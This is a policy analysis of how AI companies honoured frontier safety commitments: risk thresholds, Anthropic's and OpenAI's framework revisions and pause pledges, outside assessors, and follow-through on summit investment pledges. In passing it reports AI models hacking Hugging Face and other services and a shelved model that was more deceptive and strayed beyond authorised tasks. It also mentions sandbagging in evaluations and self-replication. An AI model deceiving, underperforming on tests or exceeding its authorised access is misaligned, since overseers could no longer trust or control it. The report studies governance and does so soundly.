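Under Paragraph II of the commitments, as archived by AGORA, signatories should define a threshold for intolerable risk with input from outsiders, explain it, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They should also have a way to assess whether a model has breached the threshold.

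OpenAI and Anthropic both have thresholds for biological weapons and for AI that automates AI research. Automated research matters for loss of control because it could produce new dangers faster than people can check for them. The Anthropic wording below comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, and the OpenAI wording comes from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI still applied the framework's Critical level to Astra in September.

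**Biological weapons.** A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives people with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what they could have done with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's similar threshold for known types of weapon covers models that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

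Suppose that in a trial, 12 of 100 science graduates complete a dangerous procedure with the model's help, and 6 of 100 complete it without. The model doubles the success rate, but most people still fail. Readers could disagree about whether that help is significant, and neither threshold would show who was right.

Anthropic's earlier wording, which METR quoted in March 2025, called for comparing attackers who had the model with attackers who had only the online resources of 2023, assuming that both had funding and up to a year. The 2026 wording omits these details. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, revised in May 2026, is much more precise. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon must also be capable of doing as much harm as COVID-19.

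**Automated AI research.** These thresholds include numbers. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it makes AI progress five times faster than in 2024 for several months. At that speed, an advance like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model would take about four weeks, so waiting three months for confirmation would allow about three more generations of models. The speed test could therefore confirm a breach only after the danger had grown considerably, and an early warning would have to come from judging that the agent was superhuman.

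Anthropic's threshold is lower in one respect, because a doubling of the rate of progress may be enough if it is plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and that progress will accelerate further. In the company's example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Alternatively, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

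If AI tripled the pace of progress, it could meet Anthropic's speed test but not OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because the companies measure progress differently, but it shows how far apart two thresholds for the same danger can be.

| Requirement | OpenAI, biological (High) | Anthropic, biological (known weapons) | OpenAI, AI research (Critical) | Anthropic, AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
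| Defined level | Partly: "meaningful" help | Partly: "significantly help" | Yes: five times the speed of 2024 | Yes: double the rate, or full replacement of staff |
| Way to assess breach | Partly: tests plus judgement | Partly: evidence varies by model | Partly: the speed test takes months | Partly: cause of a speed-up is hard to establish |
| Outside input | Partly: experts inform the threat models | Little: outsiders review risk reports, not definitions | Partly: as for biology | Little: as for biology |
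| Explanation | Partly: why it tracks the risk, less on why the line is there | Little | Partly: as for biology | Yes: reasons and a log of revisions |
| Examples | Partly: kinds of help, few situations | Little | Yes: o1 to o3 in four weeks | Yes: the 81-fold gain |

None of the four thresholds comes with an adequate way to assess whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes tests with preset performance levels that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, but it doesn't list those levels, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

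The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with disclosing an unusual amount about Astra, including facts that did not help the company. But it objects that OpenAI invented the "Critical" level, owns the scale and did the assessment, so nobody outside can tell whether the level matches any other developer's. Shared government thresholds would have addressed this objection.

### What a numerical limit would look like

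A company could state its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, as a number instead of using words such as "significant". The number is usually the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

Take an attack that would kill 5,000 people, which falls within the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). Suppose that ten groups a year attempt such an attack, that a model without safeguards would raise each group's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, and that safeguards stop 99% of the groups from getting this help. The model's contribution is then:

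10 attempts × 0.002 × 0.01 × 5,000 deaths = 1 expected death a year

If the company's limit is two expected deaths a year, it can release the model. If the safeguards stop only 95% of the groups, expected deaths rise to five a year and the company can't release it.

Nobody has good figures to put into this calculation. Very few groups have ever tried to carry out such an attack, and a laboratory trial with volunteers is a poor guide to what a terrorist cell would achieve. If the number of groups, the increase in their chances of success and the share that gets past the safeguards could each be ten times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere from 0.001 to 1,000 deaths a year, so a company could get almost any result it wanted by choosing its assumptions.

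A single limit would also treat very different dangers alike. Two expected deaths a year could mean a 1 in 2,500 chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people, or a 1 in 25 chance of one that kills 50. A company that found the second unacceptable would need separate limits for harms of different sizes.

METR noted in 2025 that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk. OpenAI says it considers both the scale and the probability of harm and keeps risks "within acceptable levels", but gives no figure for those levels. Anthropic says on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) that its new risk reports "quantify risk", but its policy sets no numerical limit for those estimates.

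Companies probably have reasons besides uncertainty for not stating a limit. A company that published a limit of two expected deaths a year would be telling the public how many deaths it was prepared to accept, and a victim's lawyer could quote the figure in court. Outsiders could also run their own estimates and accuse the company of exceeding its limit. The nonprofit SaferAI grades companies' risk management, including their risk tolerance. A company that releases a powerful model has accepted some level of risk, and declining to state that level mainly makes the decision harder to challenge.

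### Whether companies have to be this vague

Microsoft justifies setting thresholds in words by saying that understanding of these risks is "nascent and evolving", in a passage of its framework that METR quotes. Anthropic made this argument in more detail in October 2024, when it stopped specifying its tests in advance. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise alarms too early, and that its most accurate tests changed often.

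Anthropic's own experience supports this. Its first policy, from 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not require those safeguards, and made it a trigger for further testing instead.

Numerical thresholds haven't solved the problem either. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and says that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision covered cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but something else, such as a chip shortage, slows it equally. Anthropic decided that this would not breach the speed test, since overall progress would be steady, even though AI would be contributing as much as in a case that would breach it.

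The argument against vague thresholds starts from the Seoul text, which says it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". G42's biological threshold, as METR quotes it, begins with an AI whose capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats", a description that also fits a search engine. The framework then describes help for someone with only introductory biology experience, which is more specific, but "facilitate" still covers everything from a reading list to a complete protocol. If a company can describe any test result as falling short of its threshold, the threshold doesn't restrict it.

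Because the science is immature, companies have good reason not to publish a limit on expected deaths, but much less reason to withhold the test result that would count as a breach. A company could announce before an uplift trial that it would treat a rise of, say, ten percentage points in the success rate as "meaningful", and change the figure later if it proved wrong. The Seoul commitments expressly allow such changes as long as the company explains them. OpenAI already sets performance levels in advance for some of its tests, so it would only have to publish them, leaving out any details that could help an attacker.

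Published levels would not remove the need for judgement, because tests can understate what a model can do. OpenAI's framework lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a test than in real use, as a subject for further research. Constantin reported that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

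How a company handles doubt therefore matters as much as where it puts the threshold. With Astra, OpenAI began to tighten security when it could no longer rule out that the threshold had been crossed, more than three weeks before it concluded that it had been. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Its policy at the time required a similar analysis, of the risks from models that pursue unintended goals, once a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic, like OpenAI, therefore took some of the precautions that a crossed threshold would have required while it was still unsure.

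## Obeying a framework, and changing it

Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten clauses that could have forced them to stop work on a dangerous model, and both published their reasons, as the Seoul commitments require. Both also held models back in 2026. In two prominent cases, Anthropic gave a model only to selected users and OpenAI shelved one, but neither company's published framework clearly required the decision. These cases are good evidence of caution but weaker evidence that companies obey their frameworks.

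### Adherence, breach and well-timed revision

A company breaches its framework if it fails to do what the version in force requires. Suppose a company promises to stop training at a certain level of capability, then deletes the promise when it sees its models getting close to that level. It has not breached its framework, because no model had reached the level, but it has removed the promise just before it would have had to stop training.

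The Seoul commitments, as archived by AGORA, let companies change their approaches as the science develops. This freedom is justified because companies wrote the early frameworks for models that did not exist yet, and a company that could never correct a mistake would have to follow a bad rule or ignore it. In return, the company has to give its reasons in public. These reasons help outsiders tell whether the company has found a better rule or finds the old one inconvenient, but only if the company addresses the particular clause that changed.

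Anthropic gave a reason of this kind in May 2025, when it narrowed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, shortly before putting them into effect that month. The security measures in ASL-3 are meant to stop thieves from stealing a model's weights. Version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer required those measures to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic's published argument, which readers can dispute, was that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by defeating its safeguards than by theft.

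### Anthropic's pause pledge before and after February 2026

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic publicly promised to develop and release potentially catastrophic models only with safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those were not possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

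Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. The exception in the 2023 policy had applied only in an "extreme emergency", according to Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research group, but Anthropic broadened it in the second version.

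Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It introduced Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is proceeding. It also gave a bigger role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
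| General promise | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Some plans that hold whatever rivals do; stricter measures are recommendations for the whole industry |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Anthropic will maintain or improve them |
| Safeguards not ready | Interim measures, then withdraw the model or delete its weights | No such sequence |
| Duty to pause or delay | Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay highly capable models only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safety measures |
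| Rivals without safeguards | Anthropic may lower its requirements, but must acknowledge the risk and press for regulation | Anthropic must analyse its rivals and report on its advocacy; the board and the Trust must approve if this reasoning is central to going ahead |
| Automated AI research | A written case that the risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A single, higher threshold; the written case is a recommendation for the industry |
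| Security against hostile states | Required at the higher threshold for AI research | A recommendation for the industry |

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it had found thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the company blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. Third, it said that one company might be unable to meet the higher security requirements alone, and cited a RAND report that called the strictest standard "currently not possible".

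These reasons rested on an argument about competition. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

Only the first of these reasons is mainly about science. The Seoul text allows revision because the science is unsettled, and does not mention rivals or the political climate. Nor does its paragraph IV make the pause depend on what rivals do. Anthropic explained itself fully, but partly with reasons of a kind the commitments did not anticipate. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic named the Seoul commitments among the promises the policy helped to satisfy, but the introduction to version 3.0 has no such sentence.

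Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Two weeks earlier, it had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required only a written case about the risks, so there is no sign that Anthropic was escaping an imminent pause, but it did remove a duty that was close to applying.

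Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argued that breaking a pause pledge would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas a report that admits to high risk and justifies deployment will attract less attention. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments. They feared that other companies would weaken their own pledges without copying the new reports. They added that if the problem is that no company can act alone, by Anthropic's own logic it should push harder for regulation.

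They still came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the footnote had always given it a way to avoid doing so. Using the footnote would have given the company an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They preferred an honest policy to a pledge that Anthropic would not keep.

That is a good defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it does not show that the company had to drop the pledge when it did. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and the footnote already covered that situation. The company could have kept the pledge until it needed the exception, and then explained publicly why it was using it. Instead, it replaced strict requirements that it needed a reason to relax with looser ones that it has to tighten only if its rivals do or if it has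 a clear lead.

Anthropic met the duty to explain why it dropped the pause pledge by publishing its reasons on the day the new policy took effect. But according to GovAI, the new policy gave no explanation for removing radiological and nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations. After questions from readers, Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate. In the current text, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where the policy does not require it, which is a statement of intent that the company could hardly breach.

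### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI kept a firmer rule on paper. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires the company to "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. Under this wording, OpenAI can end the halt once it has written down suitable controls, although the framework separately requires safeguards during development.

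Under the same update, described in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasoned that a careless release elsewhere would raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce that risk.

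This clause is narrower than the footnote in Anthropic's old policy, which Anthropic could have used when a rival was merely about to pass a threshold. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported criticism of it from Max Tegmark, among others. Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which grades the companies' safety practices. Such a clause risks letting the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival helps only a little, because even weak safeguards would be stronger than those of a rival that has none.

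OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. In the first version of its framework, a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests would have reached the Critical level. The company explained that such risks did not fit its new definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi agreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that many aspects of the problem need a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from dealing with it. OpenAI had still met its duty to explain, which only requires a company to give its reasons.

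Google DeepMind's first framework, of May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment, or adding other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, the company cautioned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because one developer's precautions do little for society if its competitors have none. Meta's framework of the same month was stricter on one point, calling for development to stop if a model posed a "critical" risk that Meta could not mitigate. Both companies have since replaced their February 2025 versions, which show what they promised around the time of the Paris deadline.

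| Company | Duty to stop | Condition about rivals | Reasons published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General duty dropped in February 2026; delay required in two situations | Central to the current policy | Yes for the pause pledge; no for some dropped risks |
| OpenAI | Halt at the Critical level (April 2025) | Requirements may fall after a rival's release | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Hold, or take other precautions (May 2024) | Adoption may depend on others (February 2025) | Yes for the condition; 2026 version not compared |
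| Meta | Stop at "critical" risk (February 2025) | Not compared | 2026 version not compared |

### Models that companies held back

The clearest case of a framework leading a company to stop work is OpenAI's partial pause on Astra. OpenAI announced the pause on 7 August 2026, when it suspected that the model had reached the Critical level, a threshold it had set before Astra existed. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

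OpenAI halted only some of the work, letting Astra work continue where stricter security controls were in place. This is consistent with a rule that requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate controls, though "halt further development" could be read as requiring a complete stop.

OpenAI took two other steps that month that are harder to credit to the framework. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI linked both steps to the evidence about Astra and to the July break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) presented the pause as a response to the break-in, in which the models also hacked four other services. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according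 to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Whatever the motive, these steps required computing power and interrupted work. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would need about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious security violation is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. As eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted, the company did not say when the largest run would resume.

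Accounts also conflicted that month over whether OpenAI still had the staff to carry out its framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI said the team remained. The dispute matters because the Seoul signatories promised to assign roles and sufficient resources to this work.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could use it to secure their software, and cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. The company's policy did not require this restriction. Anthropic had removed the policy's references to cyber operations in February, so it contained no threshold for hacking. The old policy, version 2.2, would have fitted the decision better, because it listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment and mentioned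 "phased deployments" as a possible response.

The danger Anthropic cited was at least partly real. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was much better than expected at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic may also have had commercial motives, since a model too dangerous to sell widely attracts much attention. In June the company publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had delayed general release until it had safeguards, much as a pause pledge is supposed to require, although no such pledge applied.

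**GPT-6.1 Astra.** In September 2026, OpenAI shelved this successor to Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

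OpenAI's published framework could have supported this decision only indirectly. It tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities and has no threshold for deception, though OpenAI does require the safeguards on its most capable models to withstand any tendency to deceive that it discovers. The decision more likely came from the newer standards OpenAI announced in August, when it began to demand stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also had an obvious interest in not releasing a model that ignored instructions.

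OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. By November, stricter requirements were slowing its releases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was probably safer for the public than releasing it on schedule. But without a published standard for the alignment tests, outsiders can't tell how badly the model failed, or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to its next model if a competitor were about to overtake it. Publishing the standard would let people check the decision instead of taking it on trust.

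### Who could check adherence

Companies' own reports are the easiest source to use, and they are sometimes revealing. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of its first policy in several ways. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Outsiders probably would not have discovered this. But Anthropic itself judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it changed the policy to allow six months between evaluations instead of three.

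Employees can check more than the public can. Anthropic's staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and its board receives quarterly updates on the reports. In version 2.2, the company promised to release information about these reports periodically. Under version 3.0, it must promptly tell the board about any substantiated case that involves a serious safety risk, but only "may" tell the public. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were to see them, but the company said some information was too sensitive to share that widely as it grew.

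Anthropic also promises to commission a third-party compliance review about once a year. The reviewer assesses whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its judgements were right. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time and with the right people's approval, even if the report badly underestimated the danger. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the review, so the review may do little for public confidence.

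Outside experts are supposed to assess those judgements in a separate review of the Risk Reports. Anthropic must arrange a review if a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information important for judging the risk. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers see everything except what the company has to withhold for legal reasons, and they comment on whether its redactions are reasonable. The design is strong, but unless the Trust requests a review, Anthropic could publish many reports before it had to arrange one.

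In late 2026 both companies went further and let outside assessors work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees, and compared these evaluators to resident bank examiners. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that study how models behave: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope.

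| Check | Who carries it out | What the company may withhold or delay | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic | Details withheld for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons; it must disclose each redaction | Redacted report |
| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | A third party that Anthropic commissions | Not specified | No duty to publish |
| External review of Risk Reports | Experts approved by the Trust | From reviewers, only what the law or its legal rights require | Normally a written review; the Trust may ask for a private one |
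| Embedded assessors at Anthropic | Six METR staff | It can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | METR's reports |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays | The assessors' own publications |

OpenAI's arrangement includes more organisations, but Anthropic's seems to give its assessors freer access. The right to ask for a delay could matter a great deal, because a warning published a month after a release is of little use to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, since examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR's staff can publish their findings but can't stop a release.

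Even so, embedded assessors could settle questions that outsiders can't. If a company's framework requires it to test a model before release, an assessor with access to internal records can see when the tests finished, what the results were and who approved the release. The assessor can also see whether anyone proposed changing the rule after the results came in.

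## Money and projects announced in Paris and New Delhi, and what was delivered

Most of the money announced around the Paris and New Delhi summits is for data centres, and so far it has produced more permits and grid contracts than computing power. The largest French project, a €50 billion campus at Fouju, a village southeast of Paris, got its building permit in August 2026. The EU took almost eighteen months to invite bids for the AI "gigafactories" it announced in Paris. India's biggest pledges run into the 2030s, so it is too early to say whether the investors are keeping them.

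No summit declaration includes these sums, so an investor who backs out doesn't violate any summit text. But the sums drew much of the attention, and the columnist Parmy Olson wrote that President Emmanuel Macron had used the Paris summit "as a springboard" for his investment figure.

| Paris announcement | Amount | Who pays | Period | Kind of money | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
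| Investment in France | €109 billion | Companies and funds, including from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | "Coming years" | Mostly intentions | Some sites and grid contracts secured; total spent unknown |
| InvestAI | €200 billion | €50 billion from the EU, €150 billion from the private sector | Not specified | Target | Bidding open for gigafactories |
| Current AI | $400 million | Governments, foundations and companies | Initial endowment | Donors' commitments | Launched; grants not checked |
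| ROOST (child safety tools) | $27 million | Foundations and companies | Four years | Donors' commitments | Has published free software |
| Coalition for sustainable AI | No sum | – | No end date | Cooperation | Not checked |
| Pledge on AI at work | No sum | Companies bear their own costs | No end date | Promises about conduct | Not checked |

### The €109 billion for France

Macron announced the €109 billion on television the day before the summit opened. Firstpost's *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros*, a Reuters report, described it as private investment. The sum included "intentions" by the Canadian investor Brookfield to spend €20 billion, and financing from the UAE that might total €50 billion.

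Macron and the UAE's president signed the agreement for the UAE's money in Paris on 6 February, four days before the summit, as Fortune (2025) reported. Macron put it at between €30 billion and €50 billion, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. The signing was part of the same week of events as the summit, but anyone who saw headlines about both could easily have counted the money twice.

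The UAE and Brookfield together account for €50 billion to €70 billion of the €109 billion total, or 46% to 64%. Whether France gets close to that total therefore depends heavily on these two investors.

Almost a year later, *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026), from France's Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique, reported that 13 developers had announced projects at the summit or at Choose France, the government's investment event. More than 75% of them, so at least ten, had secured a site or were securing one. The ministry also reported that developers were seeking a total of 28.6 gigawatts (GW) of power. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.) Projects accounting for only 5.8 GW, or about 20%, had both a site and a commitment to connect it to the grid.

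The 20% figure is the better guide to progress, because the first figure includes as successes developers that are still negotiating and any that have secured one small site but are still looking for five large ones. The two percentages also seem to cover different groups, since the state was helping 52 companies by then. Neither percentage measures how much anyone had spent.

Developers had reserved 5 GW of power at the end of 2024, 14 GW in November 2025 and almost 21 GW in October 2026, according to Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026), which reports figures from The Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate. But a reservation is weak evidence that anyone will build. The Paris region's planning agency has warned that "phantom" projects can hold up the queue for connections, according to *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu'à neuf ans* (Loupia, 2026). In the most congested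 parts of the region, operators wait up to nine years for a connection, longer than it takes to get the permits and build the data centre.

The French government delivered the "fast track" it announced at the summit for connecting very large sites to the grid. The energy regulator approved the procedure in spring 2025, and RTE, which runs the high-voltage grid, signed the first contract under it in January 2026.

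### One pledge, from announcement to building permit

That first contract was for Fouju, a village of 650 people where a joint venture called Campus IA (or Campus AI) plans what its backers describe as Europe's largest AI campus. It grew out of the UAE agreement, which included money for a data centre of 1 GW. The project has since gone through these steps:

- 19 May 2025: the Emirati fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia announce the joint venture (École polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025)).
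- October and November 2025: the company consults the public on the plans.
- 26 January 2026: RTE agrees to supply 240 megawatts (MW) by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029 (RTE (2026)).
- 30 April to 30 May 2026: a commission holds the public inquiry.
- 1 June 2026: Mistral becomes the first customer, securing up to 200 MW of computing capacity.
- 2 June 2026: the construction group Eiffage announces a contract worth more than €120 million to build an electrical substation and shared infrastructure (Clemessy's *Campus AI* (2026)).
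- 29 July 2026: the state grants the environmental permits.
- 28 August 2026: the first phase gets its building permit.

The building permit is the latest confirmed step. Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline from the local group of municipalities, lists the start of work for September 2026. But its heading dates the first phase of work to 2027 and 2028, and archaeologists were due to excavate 15 hectares of the site until the end of 2026. The first three data centres should open in early 2028. That date has not changed since the consultation, although the company had hoped to have its permits and start work by mid-2026.

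That is good progress in eighteen months for a project of this size, but the funding is less certain than the permits. Campus IA's *Dossier de concertation* (2025), the public consultation file, estimates the cost of the whole campus at about €50 billion and the first phase at about €8 billion. The €50 billion includes servers and chips, and it depends partly on data-centre operators that would move onto the site later. The company planned to pay with shareholders' capital, bank loans, and further fundraising "at key stages of the project", so it did not have the full sum in hand. Eiffage's contract, the largest construction order with a published price among these steps, is worth about 1.5% of the first phase's estimated cost.

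The source of the project's funding is also disputed. In May 2026 Arnaud Bonnet, a Green member of parliament for the area, told the National Assembly that an Emirati fund was providing €40 billion. The energy minister, Maud Bregeon, defended the project as a matter of digital sovereignty but neither confirmed nor corrected the figure, according to the official record, *Implantation d'un datacenter en Seine-et-Marne*.

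Mistral's order for 200 MW is a sign of demand for the campus, but Mistral is also one of its owners. An order of that size from a company with no stake would be stronger evidence that the campus can fill its buildings.

The power supply could limit the later phases. RTE is designing the connection for up to 1,400 MW but has agreed to supply only 700 MW. Supplying more would first require stronger cables on the lines that serve the site, according to the consultation file. The project also faces local opposition. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report from June 2026, described a protest picnic of about 100 people and objections to the site's 613 backup generators. The mayor expects the site to bring in millions of euros a year in tax for a village whose annual budget is €650,000.

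In June 2026 the partners raised their goal to as much as 3 GW across France and announced the "imminent" choice of a second site, which they said would double the initial investment, according to Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026). They had not yet built the first data centre at Fouju.

### InvestAI and the gigafactories

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI in Paris to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI. The Commission uses that word for money it hopes to attract as well as money it spends. According to PYMNTS's *AI Summit*, the EU would contribute €50 billion and the private sector €150 billion. The announcement did not make clear which investments would count, so it is hard to check whether the private sector has invested its share. For example, if a company builds a data centre in Spain that it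 had planned for years, the Commission could include it or leave it out.

The gigafactories are very large computing centres for training AI models. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform described a new €20 billion fund for them at the launch. On 30 July 2026 the Commission opened bidding for up to seven, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Together they would more than double the EU's AI computing power.

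By then the cost had risen to about €30 billion. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the EU was offering €10 billion and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. But *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the €10 billion would come from Brussels and the member states together, and that only about €1 billion of it was committed. By that figure, the EU had firm money for a tenth of the public share and about 3% of the whole plan.

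The Commission has set up a competition, which is the part of the pledge it controls. Building the gigafactories by the end of the decade depends on national budgets and on investors who have not yet signed.

### Current AI and the smaller coalitions

Current AI is the foundation behind the public-interest AI platform in the Paris statement. It started with an endowment of $400 million and plans to fund open datasets, smaller and more sustainable models, and ways of holding AI developers to account, according to Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit*. This is far less than the €109 billion, but it's a much clearer promise, because one organisation holds the money and can publish what it has paid out. The launch figure doesn't show how much the donors have transferred or, more importantly for a foundation that exists to give money away, how much has reached projects.

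ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, began at the summit with about $27 million for its first four years. It makes free software that helps online services find and remove harmful material, starting with child sexual abuse. It has since published several tools that anyone can download, including Osprey, which the chat service Discord first developed to investigate abuse on its own platform. Their release doesn't show how many children they have protected.

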